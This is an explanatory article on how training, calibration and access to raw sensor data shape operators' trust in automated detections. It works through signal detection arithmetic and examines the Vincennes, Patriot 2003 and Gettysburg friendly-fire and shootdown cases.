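# Trust in automated sensor detections: how training, calibration and access to the data shape operators' reliance

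## What is an automated detection, and what does it mean to trust one?

An automated detection is a machine's report that a sensor signal contains an object of interest, often with a label such as "hostile" or "mine". Air-defence radars, mine-hunting sonars, baggage scanners and cameras with image-recognition software all produce such reports. Any of these reports may be wrong, so the operator, the person who receives them, has to decide how far to rely on each one when choosing whether to send down a diver, open a bag, turn a ship or fire a missile.

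How well operators make that decision depends a good deal on their training, on how closely the system's stated reliability matches its real accuracy, and on whether they can look at the signal behind the report. Most of the research comes from human factors, the study of people working with machines. Much of the vocabulary comes from a review, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004).

### From echo to symbol

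When a ship's radar sends out a pulse, a distant aircraft reflects a little of it, and the receiver records how much power comes back from each direction and after what delay. The delay gives the distance. The same record holds echoes from waves, rain, birds and coastline, which radar engineers call clutter, along with the receiver's own electrical noise. It already lacks most of what a person with binoculars would notice about the aircraft, such as its markings and windows.

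Filtering comes next. One common method compares the echoes of successive pulses and cancels whatever has stayed the same, which removes the echoes from hills and buildings. It can also weaken or erase the echo from a hovering helicopter, or from an aircraft that crosses the beam at constant distance, because these echoes change little from pulse to pulse.

A threshold then turns a continuous quantity into a yes or a no. In a common design, the processor takes each small cell of distance and direction, averages the power in the cells around it, and reports a detection if the cell's own power is far enough above that average. The threshold therefore rises and falls with the clutter, which keeps the rate of false alarms roughly constant. The processor discards echoes below the threshold. Unless the system also passes along the signal strength, the operator cannot distinguish an echo that barely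 cleared the threshold from one that was ten times above it.

Software links the detections from successive sweeps into a track, a running record of one detected object with its number, position, speed and assigned identity. This removes many false detections, because noise rarely resembles an object moving in a straight line at 400 knots. It also hides gaps in the detections and uncertain choices about which ones belong together. When two aircraft cross, the software must assign each later detection to one of the two tracks, and a wrong choice can transfer one aircraft's identity to the other. *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine on air and missile threats, also allows a single track to represent a whole formation of aircraft, with a field for the estimated number.

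The last step is to label the track. The doctrine describes an "ID matrix", a logic tree that sorts each track into a category such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The label alone does not show what it is based on. "Hostile" may rest on an electronic signature, or only on an aircraft's failure to follow the rules of the airspace. Operators may also apply the identity of one track to others flying close to it, a practice the doctrine calls formation assessment and describes as "guilt by association".

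The screen shows a symbol, a track number and perhaps a line for course and speed. It usually doesn't show the radar return, sonar record, image or transponder reply from which the system computed the detection. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, remark that operators rarely have access to the raw data that a diagnostic aid uses. Sonar and camera data go through a similar series of processing steps, though an image classifier may combine several of them into one computation and output a label with a score.

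### Detecting, classifying and identifying

Detection establishes that something is there. Classification establishes what kind of thing it is, such as an airliner or a fighter, or a mine or a boulder. Identification, in the military sense, establishes whose side it is on. A system can get any of these right and the next one wrong. For example, a radar may track a real aircraft with the correct height and speed but under a false identity. An operator who has learned from long experience that a system's positions are accurate has therefore learned little about whether its classifications and identifications are correct.

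*JP 3-01* separates two routes to an identity. Positive identification draws on evidence about the object itself, such as visual recognition, its point of origin, its electronic emissions or its answer to a coded query. Procedural identification draws on behaviour. Aircraft that follow the prescribed routes, heights and times count as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. The doctrine accepts that commanders will sometimes have to use the weaker route, for instance when many missiles arrive at once and waiting for certainty would let one through. (These passages come from an edition older than the reissue of April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records a one-word change in that reissue to the definition of combat identification, the process of characterising an object well enough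 to support a decision to engage.)

The coded query is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. An interrogator, usually mounted with the radar, transmits a radio signal, and a transponder on a cooperating aircraft or vehicle answers with a code. Some modes are common to military and civil aviation and give an identity number or an altitude. Others are encrypted so that an enemy cannot easily produce a valid answer. A valid encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code, and a light civil aircraft may not carry one. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) calls the encrypted Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friendly platforms, but deals mostly with what commanders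 should do when Mode 4 does not work normally. Many NATO forces have since been moving to a newer encrypted mode, but a missing reply is no more conclusive in that mode.

Some weapon systems assign identities without waiting for a person. *JP 3-01* names Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system. This makes identification faster in a crowded sky. The doctrine weighs that speed against the risks of mistaken identity, friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft that were no threat to them.

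### How often a report is right

Signal detection theory sorts the results of a yes-or-no detector into four kinds. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) sets them out for an automated alarm: a hit (an alarm with a real target), a miss (a real target and no alarm), a false alarm (an alarm and no target) and a correct rejection (neither). The hit rate is the share of real targets that the system reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets. The operator most wants to know the probability that a particular report is true. This probability, called the report's predictive value, depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all examined objects that are real targets.

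Suppose a minehunting sonar examines 1,000 contacts on the seabed and 20 of them are mines. The system has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It reports 19 of the 20 mines. It also reports 98 of the 980 harmless objects. The operator receives 117 reports, of which 19 are true, so a report is right about 16% of the time. The figures are invented, but the rule behind them is Bayes' theorem, which Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, apply to alarms in just this way. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for the base rate:

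predictive value of a report = *Hp* / (*Hp* + *F*(1 − *p*))

Now tow the same sonar through a denser minefield, with no change to the machine.

| Mines among 1,000 contacts | Mines reported | Harmless objects reported | A report is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 98 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 190 | 80 | 70% | 98.6% |
| 500 | 475 | 50 | 90% | 94.7% |

In each row, a report multiplies the odds of a mine by 9.5, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, but the operator's starting odds differ. The operator therefore has far more reason to believe a report in the 200-mine field than in the 20-mine field, and slightly less reason to believe there is no mine when the machine reports nothing.

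Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The sonar in the first row is correct on 901 of 1,000 contacts, or 90%, but a broken sonar that never reported anything would be correct on 980.

Two further quantities describe the detector itself. Sensitivity is how well it separates targets from non-targets. It is usually measured as *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], is how much evidence the detector needs before it reports a target. A negative value means it tends to report targets on weak evidence. For the sonar, *d*′ is about 2.93 and *c* about −0.18.

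A better sensor or better software can raise sensitivity, but moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. If the evidence from mines and from harmless objects follows two bell curves of equal width, a stricter threshold that cuts the false-alarm rate to 1% also cuts the hit rate to about 73%. In the 20-mine field, about 60% of reports would then be correct, but the sonar would miss five or six mines instead of one. A looser threshold that catches 99% of mines would flag about 27% of harmless objects, and about 7% of reports would be correct.

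As Dixon and colleagues point out, the designer typically sets the criterion, and the best setting depends on how common targets are and how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed mine does as much harm as 19 wasted inspections, the system should report any contact with more than a 5% chance of being a mine. It should therefore report even an object that is 90% likely to be a rock. Designers of safety systems mostly reason this way, and where a miss can sink a ship, they set a low threshold and accept the false alarms.

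When targets are rare, most of an alarm's alerts can be false, even if the alarm is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) examined this problem for cars, where collisions are uncommon, in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. A driver or sonar operator who gets repeated false alarms may begin to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

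The same arithmetic applies to an unanswered IFF query. Suppose there are 99 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, and 2% of the friendly aircraft fail to reply. About two of every three aircraft that don't reply will then be friendly.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways of relying

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the system's output. Intentions and circumstances affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance without changing trust. A crew with a minute to decide and no other source of information may act on a report it doubts.

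The distinction between trust and reliance matters for reading the evidence because trust is hard to observe. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a review of military human-machine teaming, list what researchers use instead: questionnaires, recordings of brain activity, and behaviour such as a user's willingness to take the system's advice. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, complain that studies measure well-judged trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the machine, although the two are different. Such counts measure reliance, even in studies that present them as measures of trust.

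Operators can rely on an alarm system in two ways, because it gives information both when it sounds and when it does not. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated the two responses. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance on silence is taking no precautions as long as the system reports nothing. Meyer and many later authors call the second response simply "reliance", so the word has a narrower sense in their papers. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are right, while reliance on silence should depend on how often the system is right when it reports nothing.

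People do not fully separate their trust in an aid's alarms from their trust in its silence. Dixon and colleagues had 32 students steer with a joystick while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for failures, which occurred on half the trials. For one group, an aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. Its silence was never wrong, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. Yet while the aid was silent they steered worse than a group with a perfect aid, probably because they kept checking the gauge. An aid that missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms seemed to reduce only reliance on silence. Each group had only about eight people, but Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry among 60 students who searched blurred images for a target digit after a red or green cue. The students used the green cues when 95% of the red cues were right, but showed no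 reliance on them when only 75% of the red cues were right, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both conditions. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how the students responded to the red ones.

If that carries over to the field, a low threshold has a second drawback. A run of false reports might lead operators to discount the sonar's silence too, even though in the 20-mine example the silence is right 99.9% of the time, far more often than the reports are. Neither experiment tested this effect with rare targets, since both set the base rate at one half.

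Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, or missing an event because the system did not report it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Terms vary between papers. Wickens, Clegg, Vieane and Sebok (2015) use "automation bias" when the advice is incorrect and "complacency" when the system gives no advice, while Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, use the term "over-reliance". The opposite failure is disuse, which means rejecting or ignoring automated output that would have improved the decision. Some studies of algorithms call this algorithm aversion. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting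 them.

It can be hard to tell from a single case whether an operator has judged well. How much weight a report should carry depends on the action it would trigger and on what else the operator knows. A minehunter who sends a diver to all 117 reported contacts, 98 of which are false, may still be right to do so, because an unnecessary dive does much less harm than a missed mine. A missile crew would be wrong to fire on every report that had the same 16% chance of being true.

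### Two meanings of calibration

Engineers and psychologists mean different things by "calibration". An engineer calls a system's output calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so three quarters of the contacts it marks "75% mine" are mines. Checking this requires cases with known answers, and doing so for AI models has become a field of its own.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the automation's actual capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also say that trust has poor resolution if large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust, and that it has functional specificity if the person trusts different parts of the system to different degrees. For example, an operator might trust a track's position but doubt its label.

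Calibrated trust, then, rises and falls with the system's real accuracy in the conditions at hand, and calibrated output does not guarantee it. In the experiment by Spain and Bliss, 41 students looked for hidden targets in simulated radar images, each on screen for one second, with help from an aid that stated a confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. The figures were honest: targets were present in 75%, 50% and 25% of those images. Half the design lay in a story. Some students heard that the aid was a highly advanced system, others that it was obsolete. With clear images the story made no significant difference. With poor ones it did. At a stated 50%, students with the "expert" aid reported a target on 15.7 of 24 trials on average and those with the "novice" aid on 12.8, when 12 trials actually held one. At 75% the averages were 20.3 and 17.8, against 18 real targets, and this gap was only just significant.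 The stated confidence was equally accurate for both groups, and a reputation still shifted what people did with it. (Spain and Bliss measured responses, so that the students' trust differed is an inference, if a reasonable one.)

Operators can also misread an accurate figure. When a maker correctly advertises that the sonar "detects 95% of mines", the figure is the hit rate. An operator who takes it to mean that a report is 95% likely to be a mine overestimates that probability about sixfold in the 20-mine field.

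An operator's trust can also be well calibrated when the detector's output is not. Suppose a detector attaches "90%" to reports that turn out to be right 60% of the time. An operator who has followed up several hundred of its reports may have learned to read "90%" as "a bit better than even". A newcomer who takes over the console will lack that knowledge and start from the number on the screen. The experienced operator's knowledge may also stop applying in a different sea or season, because the base rate, the clutter or both can change.

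Both kinds of calibration can be measured only against a known right answer. Benk and Sokol therefore argue that calibrated trust is a useful ideal for well-defined problems but a poor one for open-ended decisions, which have no such answer. Detection is mostly a well-defined problem, since a contact either is a mine or is not. But operators do not always find out which. A minehunter can send down a diver, whereas an air-defence crew may learn what a track was only after it has fired.

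## What went wrong when air-defence crews misjudged their own radar and identification data?

In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* misread correct radar data showing that an airliner was climbing, and shot it down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews destroyed two allied aircraft after accepting their system's incorrect classification of them as missiles. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two jets from its own carrier group while the operators on watch believed that their faulty identification equipment was working. Relying more on the system might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped in Iraq, where the system itself misclassified the aircraft.

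### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai on the morning of 3 July 1988, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that airliners shared with fighters. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. About seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles hit the aircraft and killed the 290 or so people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists of his findings and endorsements by two senior officers. The ship's computers had recorded the track second by second, along with the buttons that operators pressed at many of the consoles, so his team could compare the recorded data with what the crew remembered.

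The Aegis radar detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles, just above the runway, and the recorded altitude then rose steadily to 13,500 feet. The aircraft's only response to the system's IFF queries was code 6760 in Mode III, a mode that both airliners and military aircraft use. It flew inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide, a little over three miles from the centre line. One of the ship's large screens showed the corridor as a single line, which may have made a normal flight look off course. The captain, William Rogers, later gave the aircraft's distance from the centre line as one of his reasons for suspicion.

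The Department of Defense findings do not support some later accounts in which the Aegis system identified Flight 655 as an airliner and the crew overruled it. Ships had standing instructions to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator gave Flight 655 that label as it crossed the coast. The radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size from its echo. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14 fighter. The recorded data fitted an airliner but did not rule out a fighter, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along the civil corridors and answered in Mode III.

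The crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 came largely from one reading on a separate instrument. The identification supervisor had an indicator that displayed IFF replies from a distance he had to set by hand. He selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the aircraft towards the ship, but the indicator still accepted replies from the distance he had first set, near the airfield. During that time it displayed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attached a stray reply to the wrong aircraft. The reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, since the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far along the surface.

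The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit. Several people also believed they had heard "F-14" from the ship's intelligence section, though the operator there denied saying it. Another crew member then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen, so anyone who looked at it afterwards saw the crew's own conclusion.

The crew had several ways to test the conclusion. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the command team, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. The main computer never held a Mode II reply for the track. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The room also had an airline timetable. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's historical command, reports that a sailor searched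 it and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The reports about altitude are harder to explain. Fogarty found that Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began to report that it was descending, and repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that by the end the coordinator was reportedly yelling. The Department of Defense timeline compares the recorded altitudes with those that operators later gave investigators.

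| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's recorded data (feet) | Altitudes that operators recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | 7,800; 7,000–8,000 |
| 8 (missile impact) | 13,500 | 7,000; 7,800 |

Some of the low altitudes are probably accurate readings that the operators later assigned to the wrong time. Fogarty traced one operator's 7,800 feet to 33 seconds after impact, when the wreckage was falling through that height. But Rogers testified that he heard of a descent before he fired, so misremembered readings of the wreckage cannot fully explain the accounts of a descent. The reports went out on an internal circuit that is not on the list of circuits the ship was recording, so the exact words are lost and only testimony remains for their content and timing.

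Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have read out only distances, which his listeners took for altitudes, or that he had confused the two figures on his own display. This is credible because the aircraft was at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could have been mistaken for thousands of feet. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist instead proposed "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking and, under stress, unconsciously changed the data to fit. However, they arrived after the hearing had closed and inferred their explanation from the outcome.

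The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the reports of a descent on the console directly in front of him, which displayed the aircraft's true, rising altitude. He passed them on without looking. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", he told the inquiry, explaining that he had worked with these people and found them reliable. He trusted his shipmates and left the correct machine data unread, so his error was not automation bias. Three other operators supported the coordinator's belief, but people listening to the same voice circuit can agree without adding any evidence, and Crowe doubted that the three had reached it independently.

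The display layout made the data easier to misjudge. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to look down at a small readout. Rogers did not normally use his own readout and relied on operators he thought were better trained to read theirs. He also had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. A jammed gun then forced the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots that threw books and equipment across the room. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a mode in which the IFF indicator would follow the selected track.

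### The disputed track number

Cox gives another explanation for the reported descent. The *Vincennes* had first numbered Flight 655 as track 4474, while the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had numbered it 4131. When the ships exchanged tracks over their data link, the *Vincennes* computer matched the two and kept 4131. The number 4474 then went to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about track 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

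The Department of Defense timeline supports part of this account. The track number changed within about a minute of the radar's first detection. Three minutes later, the British destroyer *Manchester* reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east as track 4474. An operator on the *Vincennes* then selected that track for five seconds, while the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Flight 655 flew at about 380 knots, but the ship's report after the shootdown gave its speed as 445.

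Fogarty nevertheless concluded that no mix-up of tracks over the data link had occurred, because two aircraft had never carried the number 4131 at the same time. This does not fully answer Cox, whose explanation depends on the reuse of 4474. Other evidence counts more strongly against Cox's explanation. The coordinator who reported the descent remembered the change to 4131 happening while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, and said he gave his reports once a mile after 11 miles. A question about the wrong number would explain one false report better than a series of them. Investigators could not recover the button presses at the consoles of Rogers and his air-defence adviser, so the tapes cannot show whether either man called up 4474. Cox's explanation remains a plausible guess, although the reuse of the number is well documented.

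### How the Navy judged the crew's training

The *Vincennes* left for the Gulf with the Navy's top ratings for training and air defence. Fogarty judged the ship adequately trained and found that no one aboard had been negligent, but several of his own findings are hard to reconcile with those conclusions. The ship deployed early and missed two exercises that normally prepared crews for the Gulf. In an exercise off the Philippines, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among other traffic, but it relied mainly on Mode IV, the encrypted IFF mode. Using Mode IV gives no practice in telling an airliner from an enemy fighter, because neither answers in that mode.

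Rogers had also rearranged his air-defence team for the Gulf. He moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him and had that officer talk to headquarters by radio as well. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying, took over the ship's air-defence console. The tapes record him pressing the wrong buttons several times when prompted to select a weapon. He pressed the right one three seconds after Rogers had turned the firing key. The medical team believed that the coordinator thought this officer weak and began to lead in his place. Crist concluded that the rearrangement had removed a double check on what the operators reported, though he thought Rogers could not have foreseen this.

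Fogarty's recommendations pointed to a gap in training more clearly than his verdict did. He asked the Navy to practise among civil air traffic, for instance by flying some target drones on airliner routes with airliner IFF codes during live missile exercises. He also wanted operators to learn the strengths and weaknesses of the IFF indicator's different modes. In 1988 a crew could earn the top readiness rating without having practised telling an airliner from a hostile aircraft, which this crew had four minutes to do.

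### Patriot, 2003

The US Army fielded Patriot in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War has used it mainly against ballistic missiles. Its software classifies tracks and recommends engagements. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews fired on both aircraft, killing three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) is the main public account of how this happened. Hawley worked at the Army Research Laboratory, and MANPRINT is the Army's programme for matching equipment to the soldiers who use it.

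American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, all successful, and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two errors amount to about one in 20,000 flights. Neither figure is the software's false-alarm rate, which cannot be calculated without knowing how many flights passed through a Patriot radar's coverage and how often the system labelled a friendly aircraft a missile but the crew held its fire. There were about 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so the software had to be very accurate. If it had mislabelled one friendly flight in 1,000 (an invented rate), crews would have faced 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

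Boards of inquiry had already reconstructed, in classified reports, what each crew saw in the last seconds, so Hawley does not repeat that work. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory to explain how his branch had reached a point where such errors were almost inevitable. He complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators, their failure to take in what their displays showed, and an "absolute trust in automation".

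Hawley traced the crews' trust to a series of decisions. Engineers automated more and more of the work without establishing what was left for operators or whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and operator training and written procedures did not warn of it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its crews worked in a culture that Hawley summed up as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions.

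The crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. That is too little time to investigate a classification from scratch, so an operator's doubt has to rest on something learned beforehand. The most useful thing to know would have been that the software could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but Patriot's users went on believing that it would not. Even an alert operator has no basis for doubting a system at the right moment if he has never heard of its known faults. Calling the operators complacent, as Vane's phrases almost do, ignores the role of those who withheld the information. Hawley himself warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had largely done what the Army taught them to do.

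The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that replaced high-level judgement with "rote drills", and called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". According to Hawley, units practised air battles as a routine to master, much as they practised setting up the equipment, and evaluators certified them for performing that routine. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that training include "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

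Patriot's maker, Raytheon, has replied to its critics that the system worked as designed. Fogarty wrote much the same of Aegis, but the sensor data on the *Vincennes* were correct, whereas Patriot misclassified two aircraft. If Patriot's design allowed those errors, working as designed does not excuse them. Hawley objected that the Army should have judged hardware and crew together. Planners had assumed that operators would make up for the known weakness in classification, but nobody had tested that assumption.

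Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched training in 2004, after the shootdowns, but did not measure how far the crews had trusted Patriot before they fired. The laboratory's later observations are stronger because they came from a test. In 2006 the Army tested new software, written partly to correct the faults of 2003, with a newly trained unit. Simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance. Better software alone had not removed the problem, but the test could not show how much better a well-trained crew would have done with it.

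### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

The two services had divided the work between people and machines differently.

| | Aegis on the *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| People at the controls | A captain, a tactical action officer and a room of specialist operators | Two people in a van, under a battalion control post |
| Origin of the wrong identity | An operator's reading of an IFF indicator | Classification software |
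| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Less than 10 seconds for the Tornado |
| Main gap in practice | Telling airliners from fighters | Judging when the software might be wrong |

After 2003 the Army moved towards the Navy's arrangement by adding a fire coordination centre to the Patriot battalion. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, where the crew combines sensor reports and directs the ship's weapons. The Army reasoned that two people in a van could no longer understand the whole air picture while also running an engagement.

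The *Vincennes* case is a reason not to expect too much from that change. The ship had the room and the specialists, and only the captain and his tactical action officer could authorize weapons release, but the extra people passed on one another's mistakes. More staff help only if someone is assigned to recheck the data and has the standing to interrupt. These two cases also don't justify ranking the services, because a Patriot crew facing a missile seconds from impact cannot copy the procedures of a ship that has four minutes, and no one has compared the two under equal conditions.

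The Army might still have learned from the *Vincennes* case, which human-factors researchers discussed widely after 1988. But Hawley's team found no mention of it in some 20 years of the Army's assessments of how soldiers worked with Patriot.

### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

The cruiser *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, American jets were returning from strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen, which had responded with drones and cruise missiles. The *Gettysburg* crew mistook a returning F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. The crew fired a second missile at another F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

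The Navy released a redacted investigation in December 2025, and two news reports quote it at length. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, several operators told investigators that the ship's IFF often failed. The display was sometimes out of date and sometimes did not show replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to exchange positions, had also worked badly for weeks. Marine Corps Times adds that it went down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown. A helicopter landing reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the ship fired, and the early-warning aircraft overhead also had a faulty radar.

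The display therefore held much poorer evidence than the *Vincennes* had in 1988. It marked the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew acted on what investigators called an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Some people on the ship knew of the faults, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that operators coming on shift in the combat information centre did not know the IFF had malfunctioned. Incoming operators need to be told of known faults so that they can judge how far to rely on the system.

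The fault changes what a missing reply means. In the earlier example of 99 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, about two in three silent aircraft were friendly. If a fault on the ship loses half of the friendly replies, that share rises to about 98%. An operator who does not know about the fault will read the same blank on the screen as far stronger evidence of an enemy than it is. (The investigators did not publish such a calculation, and the real failure rate may have varied from minute to minute.)

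The crew might have checked the state of its own equipment, or asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. The observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. As the ship fired, a legal officer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier identified a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us". Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

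Investigators largely blamed a lack of joint training. TWZ quotes their finding that the *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The ship had taken no part in planning the night's strikes. A strike group official told the investigators that they had wanted a group exercise longer than two days, with time to find out what did not work and try something else. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little integrated training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser as contributing causes. Forceful backup means crew members challenging a mistaken action firmly enough to stop it. The summary omits the IFF and data-link faults, so someone who read only that document would attribute the shootdown to human failure. A Navy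 officer told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the service said it had spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

### Kuwait, March 2026

The United States lost three F-15E strike fighters in a shootdown in Kuwait in March 2026. Identifying the kind of error that occurred would require an official account of what the displays showed, whether IFF and the data links worked, and what the people who fired had heard about friendly flights. Without that account, blaming the loss on trust in automation would be a guess.

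### What accident reports cannot prove

Investigators start with a crew that was wrong and look for causes, but they rarely count the crews that faced similar data and were right. American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the *Vincennes* shootdown, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. In a single week of July 1988, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control area. Crews must have correctly left many airliners alone, but the Department of Defense figures do not show how often a crew first suspected one and then corrected itself. Between October 2023 and the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Houthis tried to attack Navy ships or aircraft more than 200 times. Knowing how many friendly jets crews correctly recognised in those months would be at least as useful as knowing how many they shot at.

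Without such counts, it is hard to show that a weakness found after an accident caused the accident. The *Gettysburg* had trained little with its strike group, but if other cruisers had trained just as little and made no such error, the lack of practice would explain less than the investigators suggest. The same problem applies to Patriot's rote drills, because the crews that correctly engaged nine ballistic missiles came from the same training system as the crews that shot down the two aircraft.

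The crew of the frigate *Sides* watched Flight 655 at the same time as the *Vincennes*, so the two ships can be loosely compared. Two operators on the *Sides* recognised a regular Iranian passenger flight and said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember it. The captain judged the aircraft no threat. Cox writes that he took it for an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, had a better picture than he did. If so, overtrust in Aegis did contribute to the disaster, but on the *Sides* rather than the *Vincennes*. The two ships' situations differed, however, because the *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was passing it rather than coming straight at it. Fogarty recorded that the captain of the *Sides* also considered the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, which would have reassured him even if the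 aircraft had been a fighter.

Hindsight also affects judgements about what would have happened otherwise. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that this one report was unlikely to have been decisive, since an attacker could also have approached at the aircraft's true altitude. All three had the same tapes and testimony. The record shows the aircraft's altitude to within a few hundred feet, but not whether Rogers would have decided differently if he had heard a different report.

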